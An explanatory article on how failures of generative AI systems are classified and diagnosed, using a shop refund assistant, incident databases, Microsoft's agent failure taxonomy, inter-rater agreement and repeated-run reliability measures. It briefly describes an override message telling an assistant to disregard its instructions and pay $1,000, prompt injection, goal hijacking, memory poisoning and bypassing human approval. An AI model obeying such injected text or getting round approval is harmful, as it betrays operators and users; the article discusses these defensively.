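# Failure modes of generative AI systems: how they are classified and diagnosed

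## What a failure is, and which parts of a system can fail

A generative AI system is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Most are built around a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. These systems fail in ways that older software rarely did. They state falsehoods fluently, give different answers to the same question, produce material that their developers tried to prevent, and lose track of long tasks. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, described precisely enough that people can recognise separate cases of it. Engineers sort failures into modes and trace individual failures to their causes mostly because different failures need different repairs. For example, a wrong answer can come from the model or from an outdated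 document in the system, and retraining the model would not correct the document.

A model is only one part of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, distinguishes between the two. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

### One request, followed through the system

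Suppose an online shop puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about refunds. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks whether she can send back headphones she bought 45 days ago, and the right answer is no.

The shop pays a developer for the use of a model, which the developer made in two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer refines the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can check as correct. The finished model takes in text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come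 next.

Serving software turns those probabilities into a reply. It picks one token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "Yes" a probability of 0.1, about one customer in ten will get a reply that starts with "Yes", even though nothing in the system has changed between customers.

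Before the customer's question, the model receives a system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions on what the assistant should do and when it should hand over to a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises companies to write such instructions from their existing policy documents and support scripts. Retrieval uses the question to search the shop's own documents, and the software adds the passages it finds, here from the returns policy, to the model's input. Tools connect the model to other programs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. The shop's assistant has one tool that looks up an order and another that starts a refund. A model that works in a loop like this, choosing actions and reading the results, is an agent.

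Safety filters check the customer's message or the draft reply and either pass it or block it. The guide gives the example of a message that orders the assistant to disregard its instructions and pay out $1,000. People are the last part of the system. The customer reads the reply and acts on it, perhaps by posting the headphones. For a large refund, the guide recommends that an employee approve or refuse the proposed payment.

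### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, had a vocabulary for breakdowns long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The definition of a fault includes "adjudged or hypothesized" because an investigator can observe a failure, and with good records an error, but has to infer the fault and argue for it.

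In the shop, the chain might start when an employee uploads a new policy page, which cuts the return period from 60 days to 30, but leaves the old page in the document store. The leftover page is the fault. It has no effect while customers ask about delivery times, so Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. When the customer asks about her headphones a year later, retrieval fetches the old page and the wrong rule enters the model's input. The fault is now active, and the wrong rule is the error. The model bases its reply on the old page and gives the return period as 60 days. The error becomes a failure when that reply reaches her screen, because it has then crossed the boundary of the system.

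If she had bought the headphones 20 days ago, retrieval could have fetched the same old page and the answer "yes, you can return them" would have been correct. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. A long run of good answers is therefore weaker evidence of a sound system than it appears.

The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at each system boundary. When retrieval delivers the wrong page, that is a failure of retrieval and an external fault for the model. If the boundary is drawn around the whole shop, including its employees, the wrong reply is an internal error that a colleague could still correct with a phone call. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the three terms to agents and adds that a failure can occur outside the final answer. An unauthorised disclosure is a failure whatever the answer,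 so the shop's assistant fails if it gives a customer the correct refund but shows her someone else's order along the way.

### Why the chain is harder to follow than in ordinary software

A tester can write down in advance the one correct output a payroll program should give for each employee, but often can't do this for a generative system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this difficulty as the traditional test oracle problem of how to determine whether an observed behaviour is correct. The same query can have several acceptable answers, and what is acceptable can depend on who is asking. For example, a returns policy settles whether a customer can send back her headphones, but not whether a bare "no" is good enough if they are broken and could be repaired under warranty.

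Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for rather than by its written specification, so a system can satisfy its specification and still fail. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". A workable definition of failure for generative AI is an outcome in which the system does not do what its users or operators could reasonably require of it. People will disagree about what is reasonable, but a stricter test would leave most requests without a standard for judging the output.

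Because of sampling, the assistant can answer a question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday with no change to any part. Huo and colleagues note that a developer who sees the bad answer may be unable to tell whether it reflects a real defect, an accident of sampling, something in the environment, or a mixture. Ordinary software also fails intermittently. Avižienis and colleagues call the faults behind such failures elusive, and think that most faults remaining in large, complex programs are of this type, because only a rare combination of internal state and requests triggers them. But an engineer who reconstructs that combination can usually make the program fail again. With a language model, reconstructing the exact input reproduces the failure only with some probability, unless someone also recorded or fixed the random draws.

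A generative AI system can also fail without raising an alarm. On 19 August 2026, some ChatGPT users could not sign in for about half an hour because a deployment had applied two incompatible configurations (OpenAI, 2026). They saw errors and knew that something was broken. A wrong refund answer, however, looks just like a right one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes another silent failure, in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. A logging bug stored an error page in a cache of material for the system's daily digests. The language model that read the cache turned the error text into an industry analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to its user as a routine item, and every automated test passed.

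Wu collected 22 incidents from about eight weeks of operation. Each stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code, caught almost none. Wu chose only incidents that had a silent phase, all from one system with one operator, so the figures describe how silent failures are discovered, not how common they are.

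Checks on stored data help less than one would expect. As Wang and colleagues point out, a conventional integrity check can establish that a file has not changed since it was stored, but not that an agent should rely on its contents, which depends on their meaning and source. The shop's old policy page would pass any test for file corruption. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the wrong information. A language model did the annotation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the absence of any successful corrections leaves little doubt that flagging a deviation rarely led to fixing it.

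### Component faults and design-level problems

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as a set of interacting components. A failure can start in a component or in the way the components fit together. In a component fault, one component is defective and does not do what it was supposed to do.

ChatGPT had a clear failure in February 2024, when it began to answer users with strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the nonsense to an update that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that represent tokens. The programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers, which produced the wrong words. We can call this a fault without a theory of good answers, because the programs did the arithmetic incorrectly.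 According to OpenAI's log, the issue was identified seven minutes after the company announced that it was investigating.

A design-level problem is a failure that remains even when every part meets its specification, because the specification is wrong, the parts interact badly, or the system lacks a necessary check. Wu describes a program that read a language model's output by position, in groups of three lines, but the model occasionally left a line out. The program worked as its author intended, and the model followed its formatting instructions about as reliably as language models do. The mistake was assuming that the model would always write three lines.

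Tests of the separate parts tend to miss such problems. In another of Wu's incidents, a function searched three locations for a file that the deployment process had put in a fourth. It fell back to a mode without filtering and stayed in that mode for five days. Its unit tests kept passing because the test files had been placed according to the same wrong assumption about where the file would be.

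Real cases often combine component faults with design-level problems. In the invented platform crisis, the logging bug was a component fault, but the system also had a design-level problem because nothing between the cache and the model checked whether the stored text was content. Fixing the bug would have prevented that story, but only such a check would stop the next error page that arrives by another route.

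If the shop's procedure requires staff to delete superseded policy pages, the leftover page is a fault in the document store, which does not hold what it should. If no such procedure exists, every component did its job and the problem is in the design. The file and the wrong answer are identical in both cases, so people need further tests to tell them apart, and without those tests they guess. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists wrong guesses in both directions. Teams blame the model's logic when an outside tool has broken down, and developers look for a defect in the outside tool when the model has called a function that does not exist. The paper is a classification, so it supports the claim that these mistakes happen but does not give their rate.

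### One wrong answer, several possible causes

The best-known wrong answer from a customer-service chatbot is also about a refund. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused the refund.

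Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

Many people took the case for a generative AI failure. It probably was not one. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A spokesperson later said, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the decision, suggests that it may have matched keywords to prewritten replies. Even so, the sentence that Moffatt read fits several histories:

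- An employee wrote the reply incorrectly, which would be a component fault in the script.
- The reply was correct at first, the airline changed its policy, and no procedure required anyone to update the script along with the web page. That would be a design-level problem.
- The program matched the question to a reply meant for some other kind of refund, a component fault in the matching.
- If there was a language model after all, retrieval could have supplied an outdated page, or the model could have received the right page and misstated it.

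The spokesperson's statement counts against the last of these, and so does the date, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal's decision doesn't help distinguish between the other three possibilities. The tribunal didn't need to do so, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a static page or a chatbot. To distinguish between them, an engineer would need the script and its editing history, earlier versions of the bereavement page, and a log of the answers other customers received to the same question. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, which would have been the natural response to any of the four.

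## Sorting failures into kinds

An investigator can classify an AI failure by its appearance or by its cause, and the two classifications have different uses. Anyone who reads the Air Canada chatbot's reply, for example, can see that it was false but can't tell why from the reply alone. Most published lists of AI failures sort them by one or more of four criteria: what the failure looks like, the part of the system where it arose, the stage of development at which it was introduced, and whether someone intended harm.

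### Four ways to sort one refund answer

Suppose again that retrieval fetches the shop's old policy page, and the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return her headphones.

Classified by symptom, this failure is a false statement. Many people would call it a hallucination, the usual name for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source material. Researchers who divide hallucinations into sub-types would first ask whether the model copied the figure or made it up. Sorting by symptom requires only the output and the correct answer, so a complaints clerk can do it, and the shop can notice when one kind of complaint becomes more common. But the label would be the same if the model had invented the 60 days, so the shop can't use it to work out what to repair.

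The failure belongs to the document store if we classify it by the part of the system at fault. That label indicates what to repair and, in a larger company, which team should repair it. Assigning the label requires a record of what the model received, which outsiders rarely have.

Classified by stage, this is a maintenance failure, since it arose when the policy changed. Tests before launch could not have caught it because the old page was still correct then. The shop can use this label to identify which procedure to change, in this case the one for updating policies.

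The failure is an accident when classified by intent. If a dishonest customer had planted a false policy page in the document store, retrieval would have worked the same way and the reply would have read the same, but the shop would need a different defence. The shop can measure and reduce the rate at which an accident recurs, whereas a dishonest customer who wants a refund will look for whatever gap the last repair left.

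One failure therefore has four labels, none of which can be inferred from the others. A list becomes confusing when it mixes these principles and allows each case only one entry. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces an early example, which Peter Neumann published in 1994 for computer risks in general. Its entries include mistakes in requirements, program bugs, equipment malfunction, wilful misuse and acts of God, so it mixes stage, part and intent. A program bug that someone exploits on purpose fits two entries at once. The remedy is to treat the entries as tags, so that a case can have as many as apply. Tags suit AI failures better than exclusive categories, though they make totals harder to read.

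Researchers who study models rather than products sometimes sort failures by how general and how stable the weakness is. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish fundamental failures, which come from the way language models are built and appear across many tasks, from limitations in a particular domain. They add a third type, robustness issues, for performance that looks adequate but changes when the question is slightly altered. The types overlap, since Song and colleagues treat a model's sensitivity to the order of information as both a fundamental failure and a source of robustness problems. The scheme could help a developer decide whether to change how it trains models, but it is of little use to a business that rents one.

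### What 499 public incidents show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest study to tag generative AI failures by hand. The team combined two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers practised together on a random tenth of these, then coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle every disagreement. They tagged each incident with all the failure modes that contributed to it. This produced 14 modes, grouped by the stage at which each arises.

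| Stage | Occurrences | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
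| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

A system fails to comply with contextual norms when, for example, it answers in gibberish. Undisclosed or unwelcome use covers cases such as a publisher that passes off generated art as an illustrator's work. Use is improper when someone relies on a system for professional work without checking the output, and contested when nobody can establish whether AI was involved. "Design" here includes the choice of training data, so it differs from a design-level problem.

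The counts for the four stages sum to 540, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can have several tags. The counts for the modes within a stage can also sum to more than the stage's total. The four use modes, for example, sum to 308 rather than 301, presumably because an incident with two use modes counts only once for the stage. Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents and hallucination to about 11%, but the percentages for all the modes sum to more than 100%.

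Invented court citations show why a single failure can need more than one tag. In several incidents, a chatbot made up legal precedents and someone presented them to a court. Li and colleagues tagged these incidents as both hallucination and improper use, and argue that the harm required both. If the chatbot had cited real cases, or if the lawyer had looked them up, the court would not have received false ones. With a single label, the coders would have had to blame either the software or the lawyer, which would have hidden one of the two places where the harm could have been prevented. One Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. If that is true, the developer also contributed by failing to make the limitation clear to users, which may be a third place where the harm could have been prevented.

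The scheme's ancestor is a taxonomy of AI failures from before ChatGPT. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the products work, and collected evidence that many do not. From a database of more than 800 cases they selected 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted these into four groups:

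- Impossible tasks, such as predicting from a photograph of someone's face whether that person is a criminal.
- Engineering failures. Idaho's formula for limiting disability assistance is an example, because its makers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty and built it on the rest.
- Failures after deployment, as when Google's search engine answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do.
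- Communication failures, in which a company misdescribes its product. One start-up advertised AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand.

Li and colleagues adapted this list to generative systems. They split one of its engineering categories, implementation failures, into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning and failure to comply with contextual norms. They also added modes that cover how people use a system, because so many of their incidents involved people who used one badly or for bad ends. None of their 14 modes corresponds to the original list's category of impossible tasks.

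Adding use changes what counts as a failure. Raji and colleagues kept only cases in which the technology had failed. They would have excluded a case in which someone used a voice-cloning program to imitate an executive and defraud his company, because the program did what its user wanted. Li and colleagues include such cases because they define a failure mode as any way in which a system, its makers, its users or the surrounding society causes harm or the risk of it. Under the narrower test of what users or operators could reasonably require, the fraud counts as a failure only if the program should have refused. Only some of the 198 cases of malicious use would meet that test, so it is a mistake to quote the figure as a count of AI malfunctions.

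The counts also depend on what gets into the databases. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or pictures of real people) to be over-represented because they are sensational and easy to understand. They expect too few failures of safety guardrails, since companies find many of these in testing and have no duty to publish them, and too few cases of secret AI use at work or in universities. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly are mostly missing. Journalists will rarely hear about a wrong refund answer that costs a customer $40. The ratio of 198 to 56 is therefore very weak evidence of how often malicious use and hallucination occur. The study provides better evidence that each mode exists and of which modes tend to occur together.

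Reports from ordinary users would emphasize different failures. In a follow-up study, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, nearly all of whom used generative AI. They described everyday uses of an imaginary chatbot to some participants and asked what could go wrong. About 27% of the answers mentioned hallucination and 28% mentioned poor-quality output. Very few mentioned problematic data collection or malicious use. The researchers suggest that one reason malicious use rarely came up is that most of the scenarios cast the participants as the user. Still, the survey fits the idea that most people sort failures by symptom, because the output is the only part of the system they see.

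### Failures in images and video

Of the 499 incidents, 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 more than one type of output. Hallucination was common in the text incidents, while malicious use was the most common mode for every other type. This is probably because a false claim in text can harm people who believe it even if nobody meant to deceive them, whereas images and voices do most harm as convincing fakes, which are usually made to deceive. Ordinary failures, such as an image that comes out wrong, rarely cause enough harm to be recorded as incidents, so researchers have to study them by examining the output itself.

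*Artifact-Bench* (2026) presents a taxonomy of artifacts, or visible flaws, in generated video. The researchers built it through repeated rounds of human analysis. It has three tiers: broad domains, families of failure within them, and 30 specific types within those families. A single clip can contain several types, and one flaw can belong to more than one type. For example, an arm that changes shape from frame to frame is both a deformed structure and an inconsistency over time.

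The top-level division varies from study to study. *Skyra* (2025) separates flaws in perceptual quality from violations of physical or logical laws. One of its categories, object inconsistency, covers things that vanish or appear from nowhere and people who turn into someone else during the clip. *ArtiFix* (2026), a paper on repairing such flaws, uses a model that can read images to rate how broken a region of the video looks, from 0 to 9. The model is instructed to look for content that is wrong for the real world and not merely low in resolution, such as limbs that bend like rubber and hands with the wrong number of fingers. This distinction is useful because a hand can have six fingers even in a sharp image.

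A label for a video failure has to record more than a label for a false sentence, because video failures vary in severity and duration. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts watch clips of five to eight seconds and decide whether each is physically realistic. For every violation they choose a category, describe what they saw, mark the time range and give a severity score from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (clearly implausible). A count of violations is not very useful if it treats a shadow that is slightly wrong for half a second the same as a melting face.

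All four studies sort failures by symptom because a video clip contains no retrieved page or tool call for annotators to inspect. Their categories can still suggest where to look for a cause. In five example videos, *Physion-Eval* finds that a model handled gentle processes, such as a mild flame, plausibly but produced visible errors when the process was irreversible or involved an abrupt change. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they give a developer something specific to test.

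### Lists by location, and how quickly they date

Lists written for engineers, who can see inside the systems they run, tend to sort failures by the part of the system where they occur. Vinay divides fifteen failure modes into three groups of five, according to where they arise between request and result. Reasoning failures occur inside the model even when its input is correct, and include self-contradiction and endless repetition of a step. Input and context failures happen before the model starts to write, for example when a conversation grows so long that its beginning drops out of the model's input. System and operational failures happen afterwards, in the software that acts on the model's output. Several of the modes come from MAST, an earlier taxonomy of failures in teams of agents.

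The arrangement is meant to speed up diagnosis. Besides the confusions between the model and an outside tool, Vinay describes two that begin in the input. When a request is ambiguous, the model picks one reading without asking, and the result looks like bad reasoning. When instructions conflict, the output swings between them, and teams conclude that the model is unreliable. The shop could cause this with a system prompt that requires both one-sentence answers and a full explanation of every exception to the policy.

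But the refund case exposes a weakness in the list. Vinay classes hallucination as a reasoning failure, so a tester who files the false 60 days under hallucination blames the model before anyone has checked what retrieval delivered. None of the fifteen modes covers an outdated document. The closest is a conflict with business rules, which Vinay places after the model's reply, although the shop's error occurred before the reply.

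Microsoft has revised its list of failure modes for AI agents, so the list offers some evidence on how long such lists last. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. The work came from the company's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses. The team drew on those tests, reviews by other Microsoft groups and interviews with outside developers. The list classifies each of its 27 failure modes in two ways. Security failures involve a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Hallucination, for example, is classified as an existing safety failure.

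The division between security and safety only partly matches the one between intended and accidental harm. Incorrect permissions are classed as a security failure, for example, but an agent with too much access can delete the wrong files without any attacker. An investigator who wants to know about intent has to record it separately.

Microsoft expected to update the first version of its taxonomy, and did so in June 2026, adding seven categories. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the update, three of which are changes in the technology. Free, openly available software for building agents had spread very quickly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, had become established and accumulated security flaws. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, had moved from research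 into products. The fourth reason was a year of tests on agents in actual use, which confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others and revealed unforeseen failures.

Some of the new categories could hardly have been on the 2025 list, such as abuse of the new connection standard and images that look harmless to people but contain instructions for an agent that reads the screen. Others refine older categories. For example, goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal without taking over the agent itself, is now separate from agent compromise.

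Microsoft singles out three older entries as frequent in its tests, all from the "existing" half of the grid: ways around human approval, false information planted in an agent's memory, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, as if its user had given them. So after about fourteen months the broad divisions and general mechanisms still applied, while the entries that depended on particular technology needed additions. The label "novel" will go out of date fastest, since a failure loses it as soon as someone observes it in a simpler system.

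One revision by one company is thin evidence for a general rate of ageing. All seven additions concern security, probably because red teams look for attacks. A year of attacks will not reveal much about other failures, such as users growing too attached to an agent, which the 2025 list includes. The incident databases are similarly biased towards failures that make the news. Anyone who adopts a published list should find out how its authors collected their cases, because that determines which failures they could have seen.

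### Building a list from one's own records

For a single product, its own traces are the better starting point. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run of a system. For the shop, it would contain the customer's question, the retrieved passages, any order lookups and the reply.

Sorting begins with free labelling, in which someone reads perhaps 200 conversations and writes a short, plain note on every failure without choosing from a list. Each note should record what was observed, such as "Said 60 days, current policy is 30", rather than guess at the cause, as "Model confused about policy" does. The sample should include conversations picked at random as well as complaints, since a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

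The next step is to merge the notes into categories. Raji and colleagues alternated between tagging and meeting to update, merge and group their tags. Li and colleagues started from existing taxonomies and revised them as the incidents required. A ready-made list saves time, but people tend to find what is on it. The shop might never have created a category for outdated documents if it had started from Vinay's list of fifteen. Each category needs a written definition and at least one borderline case, with a decision on whether it belongs. Otherwise two people will disagree about, for example, whether a reply that gives the right return period but the wrong start date counts as a wrong return period.

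The definitions then need a test. Two people label the same new set of failures independently, and someone compares the results. The simplest comparison is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this flatters them, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that. If *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion to expect by chance, then

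κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The numerator is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two raters sort 100 failures into "hallucination" and "other". Both label 40 as hallucination and 45 as other. Of the remaining 15, the first rater alone labels 8 as hallucination and the second rater alone labels 7 as hallucination.

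| | Second rater: hallucination | Second rater: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: hallucination | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| First rater: other | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 0.85. The first rater used "hallucination" for 48% of the cases and the second for 47%, so by chance both would use it for 0.48 × 0.47 = 0.2256 of the cases. They would both choose "other" for 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.2756. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.5012, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5012) / (1 − 0.5012), or about 0.70. The raters achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement over chance.

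Kappa depends heavily on how common the categories are. If the same raters had agreed on 5 cases labeled "hallucination" and 80 labeled "other", with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of cases. But chance agreement would be 0.78, since two people who call nearly everything "other" will mostly agree, and kappa would fall to about 0.31. The shop should therefore look at the table as well as kappa. If a failure can have several tags, it should calculate kappa separately for each tag, as a yes-or-no choice.

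A low kappa usually means that a definition is unclear, and the disagreements show where. The remedy is to rewrite the definition and test it on new cases, because the raters will remember their discussion of the old ones. Li and colleagues settled disagreements about their 499 incidents by discussion. This is a sensible way to reach one final label per case, but the final labels do not show how often the raters first disagreed.

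The 2026 follow-up gives some idea of how clear those categories are to other people. Li and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios to illustrate 12 of the 14 modes and showed each to four experts from a panel of eight. The experts chose the modes they thought applied, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed with the explanation in 21 scenarios. This is a lenient test, since it is easier to accept an explanation than to arrive at it independently. The researchers moved two of the other three scenarios to a different category. In four of the 21, at least three experts had also picked a second mode. The researchers wrote one of these four, about a legal letter with invented precedents, to illustrate a lack of transparency, but the experts also saw it as hallucination.

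The category "unanticipated use" caused the most trouble. One expert could not say when a use of a general-purpose chatbot counts as unanticipated. The category would be easier to apply to the shop's assistant, which has a defined purpose.

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the categories correspond to causes. Suppose two raters at the shop read only the replies and agree on all 60 cases of "wrong return period". The traces then show that the model received the old policy page in 35 cases, and that it received the right page but misstated it in the other 25. The category therefore contains two faults that need different repairs. One fault can also produce failures in several categories. The old page might lead to a false answer for one customer and a self-contradictory reply for another, whose question retrieved both the old and current pages.

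Agreement shows that people can apply a definition in the same way. To find out whether a category has one cause, the shop has to remove a suspected cause and see whether the failures stop. Suppose it deletes the old page and reruns all 60 questions. If the wrong answers stop in about 35 cases and continue in the rest, it should split the category.

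## Checking whether a failure repeats

Before looking for the cause of a failure, an investigator should rerun the failing case many times without changing anything. Suppose a customer complains that a shop's assistant promised her a refund on headphones she bought 45 days earlier. An engineer asks the assistant the same question once, gets the correct answer and closes the complaint. If the assistant answers that question wrongly in 30% of runs, the engineer had a 70% chance of seeing a correct answer, so the single run provided almost no evidence against her complaint.

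The same arithmetic can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the engineer collects 100 conversations in which the assistant got this question wrong, rewrites the system prompt and reruns them. Even if the new prompt makes no difference, the assistant will answer correctly in about 70 of the reruns, because it would have done so with the old prompt too. A fair test compares fresh runs of the old prompt with fresh runs of the new one.

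A good rerun starts from the trace and keeps the system prompt, settings and model version the same. The engineer first reruns the whole system from the customer's question, then sends the exact input recorded in the trace to the model alone. If the output varies when the whole system runs but not when the model runs alone, the variation comes from retrieval or a tool. For example, the search may return the old policy page only some of the time.

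Inconsistency is also a failure in itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Whatever the airline's policy, at least two of those decisions are wrong, and customers with identical claims get different treatment.

### What repeated runs can establish

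Two assistants can both score about 90% when each task is run once, yet differ in how often their failures repeat. Assistant A has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently on each run. Assistant B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each task is run eight times, A can be expected to succeed on all eight runs for about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), while B does so for 90%.

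Researchers separate such cases using pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half succeed. The airline's agent, which approved in three of five runs, would score 0.04 if approval was correct.

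| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A and B need different diagnoses. B's engineers can list the tasks that fail, look for what they have in common and send those tasks to staff in the meantime. A's engineers have no such list, so they have to find out how good and bad runs of the same task differ. Telling A from B takes more runs than one might expect. A task with a 90% success rate passes five runs in a row 59% of the time, so after five runs per task most of A's tasks would look completely reliable.

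A system that passes every test run may still fail later. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05. For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 runs puts the failure rate below about 1%, whereas no failures in 20 runs only puts it below about 14% by the exact calculation.

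The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. Results from 300 runs in one quiet hour may not hold on a busy afternoon, and repeating one question 300 times provides no evidence about any other question.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 18 recent models. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related prompts, such as prompts to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers ran each prompt six times per model and used the results to estimate the probability that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each (16 correct answers in total). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

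The same data show which kind of unreliability a model has. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. It gave 16 correct answers in a row for 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% or so expected if its errors had fallen at random across prompts and runs. Its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it failed nearly every time, so it is close to Assistant B. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, solved 85% of prompts at least once in four tries but only 61% on all four, so it has much more of Assistant A's problem. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts with mixed results.

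Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability, since the models solve nearly every task family at least once in 16 tries. This seems too generous, because a model gets credit for a family if it solves any one of the four prompts. A model that fails a prompt six times out of six seems to lack the ability to solve it, even if it solves another prompt in the same family.

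The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on their test panel had failed, so the percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. People working without calculators or other tools got 91% of the original prompts right, so the questions were not trivial for them. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual perception errors, so a business that uses only text should expect a different pattern.

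### Sampling and server arithmetic

Once reruns show that a system's answers vary, the next step is to find the cause. Random sampling is the easiest cause to test because most serving software has a setting for it, called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If the model gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%, then at *T* = 0.5 "No" rises to 98.8%. At *T* = 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

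If rerunning the recorded input at temperature zero removes the variation, sampling caused it. The failure may remain, though. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, an assistant that was right 40% of the time will never be right at temperature zero. Some models also don't offer this setting. Rabanser and colleagues note that this is true of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

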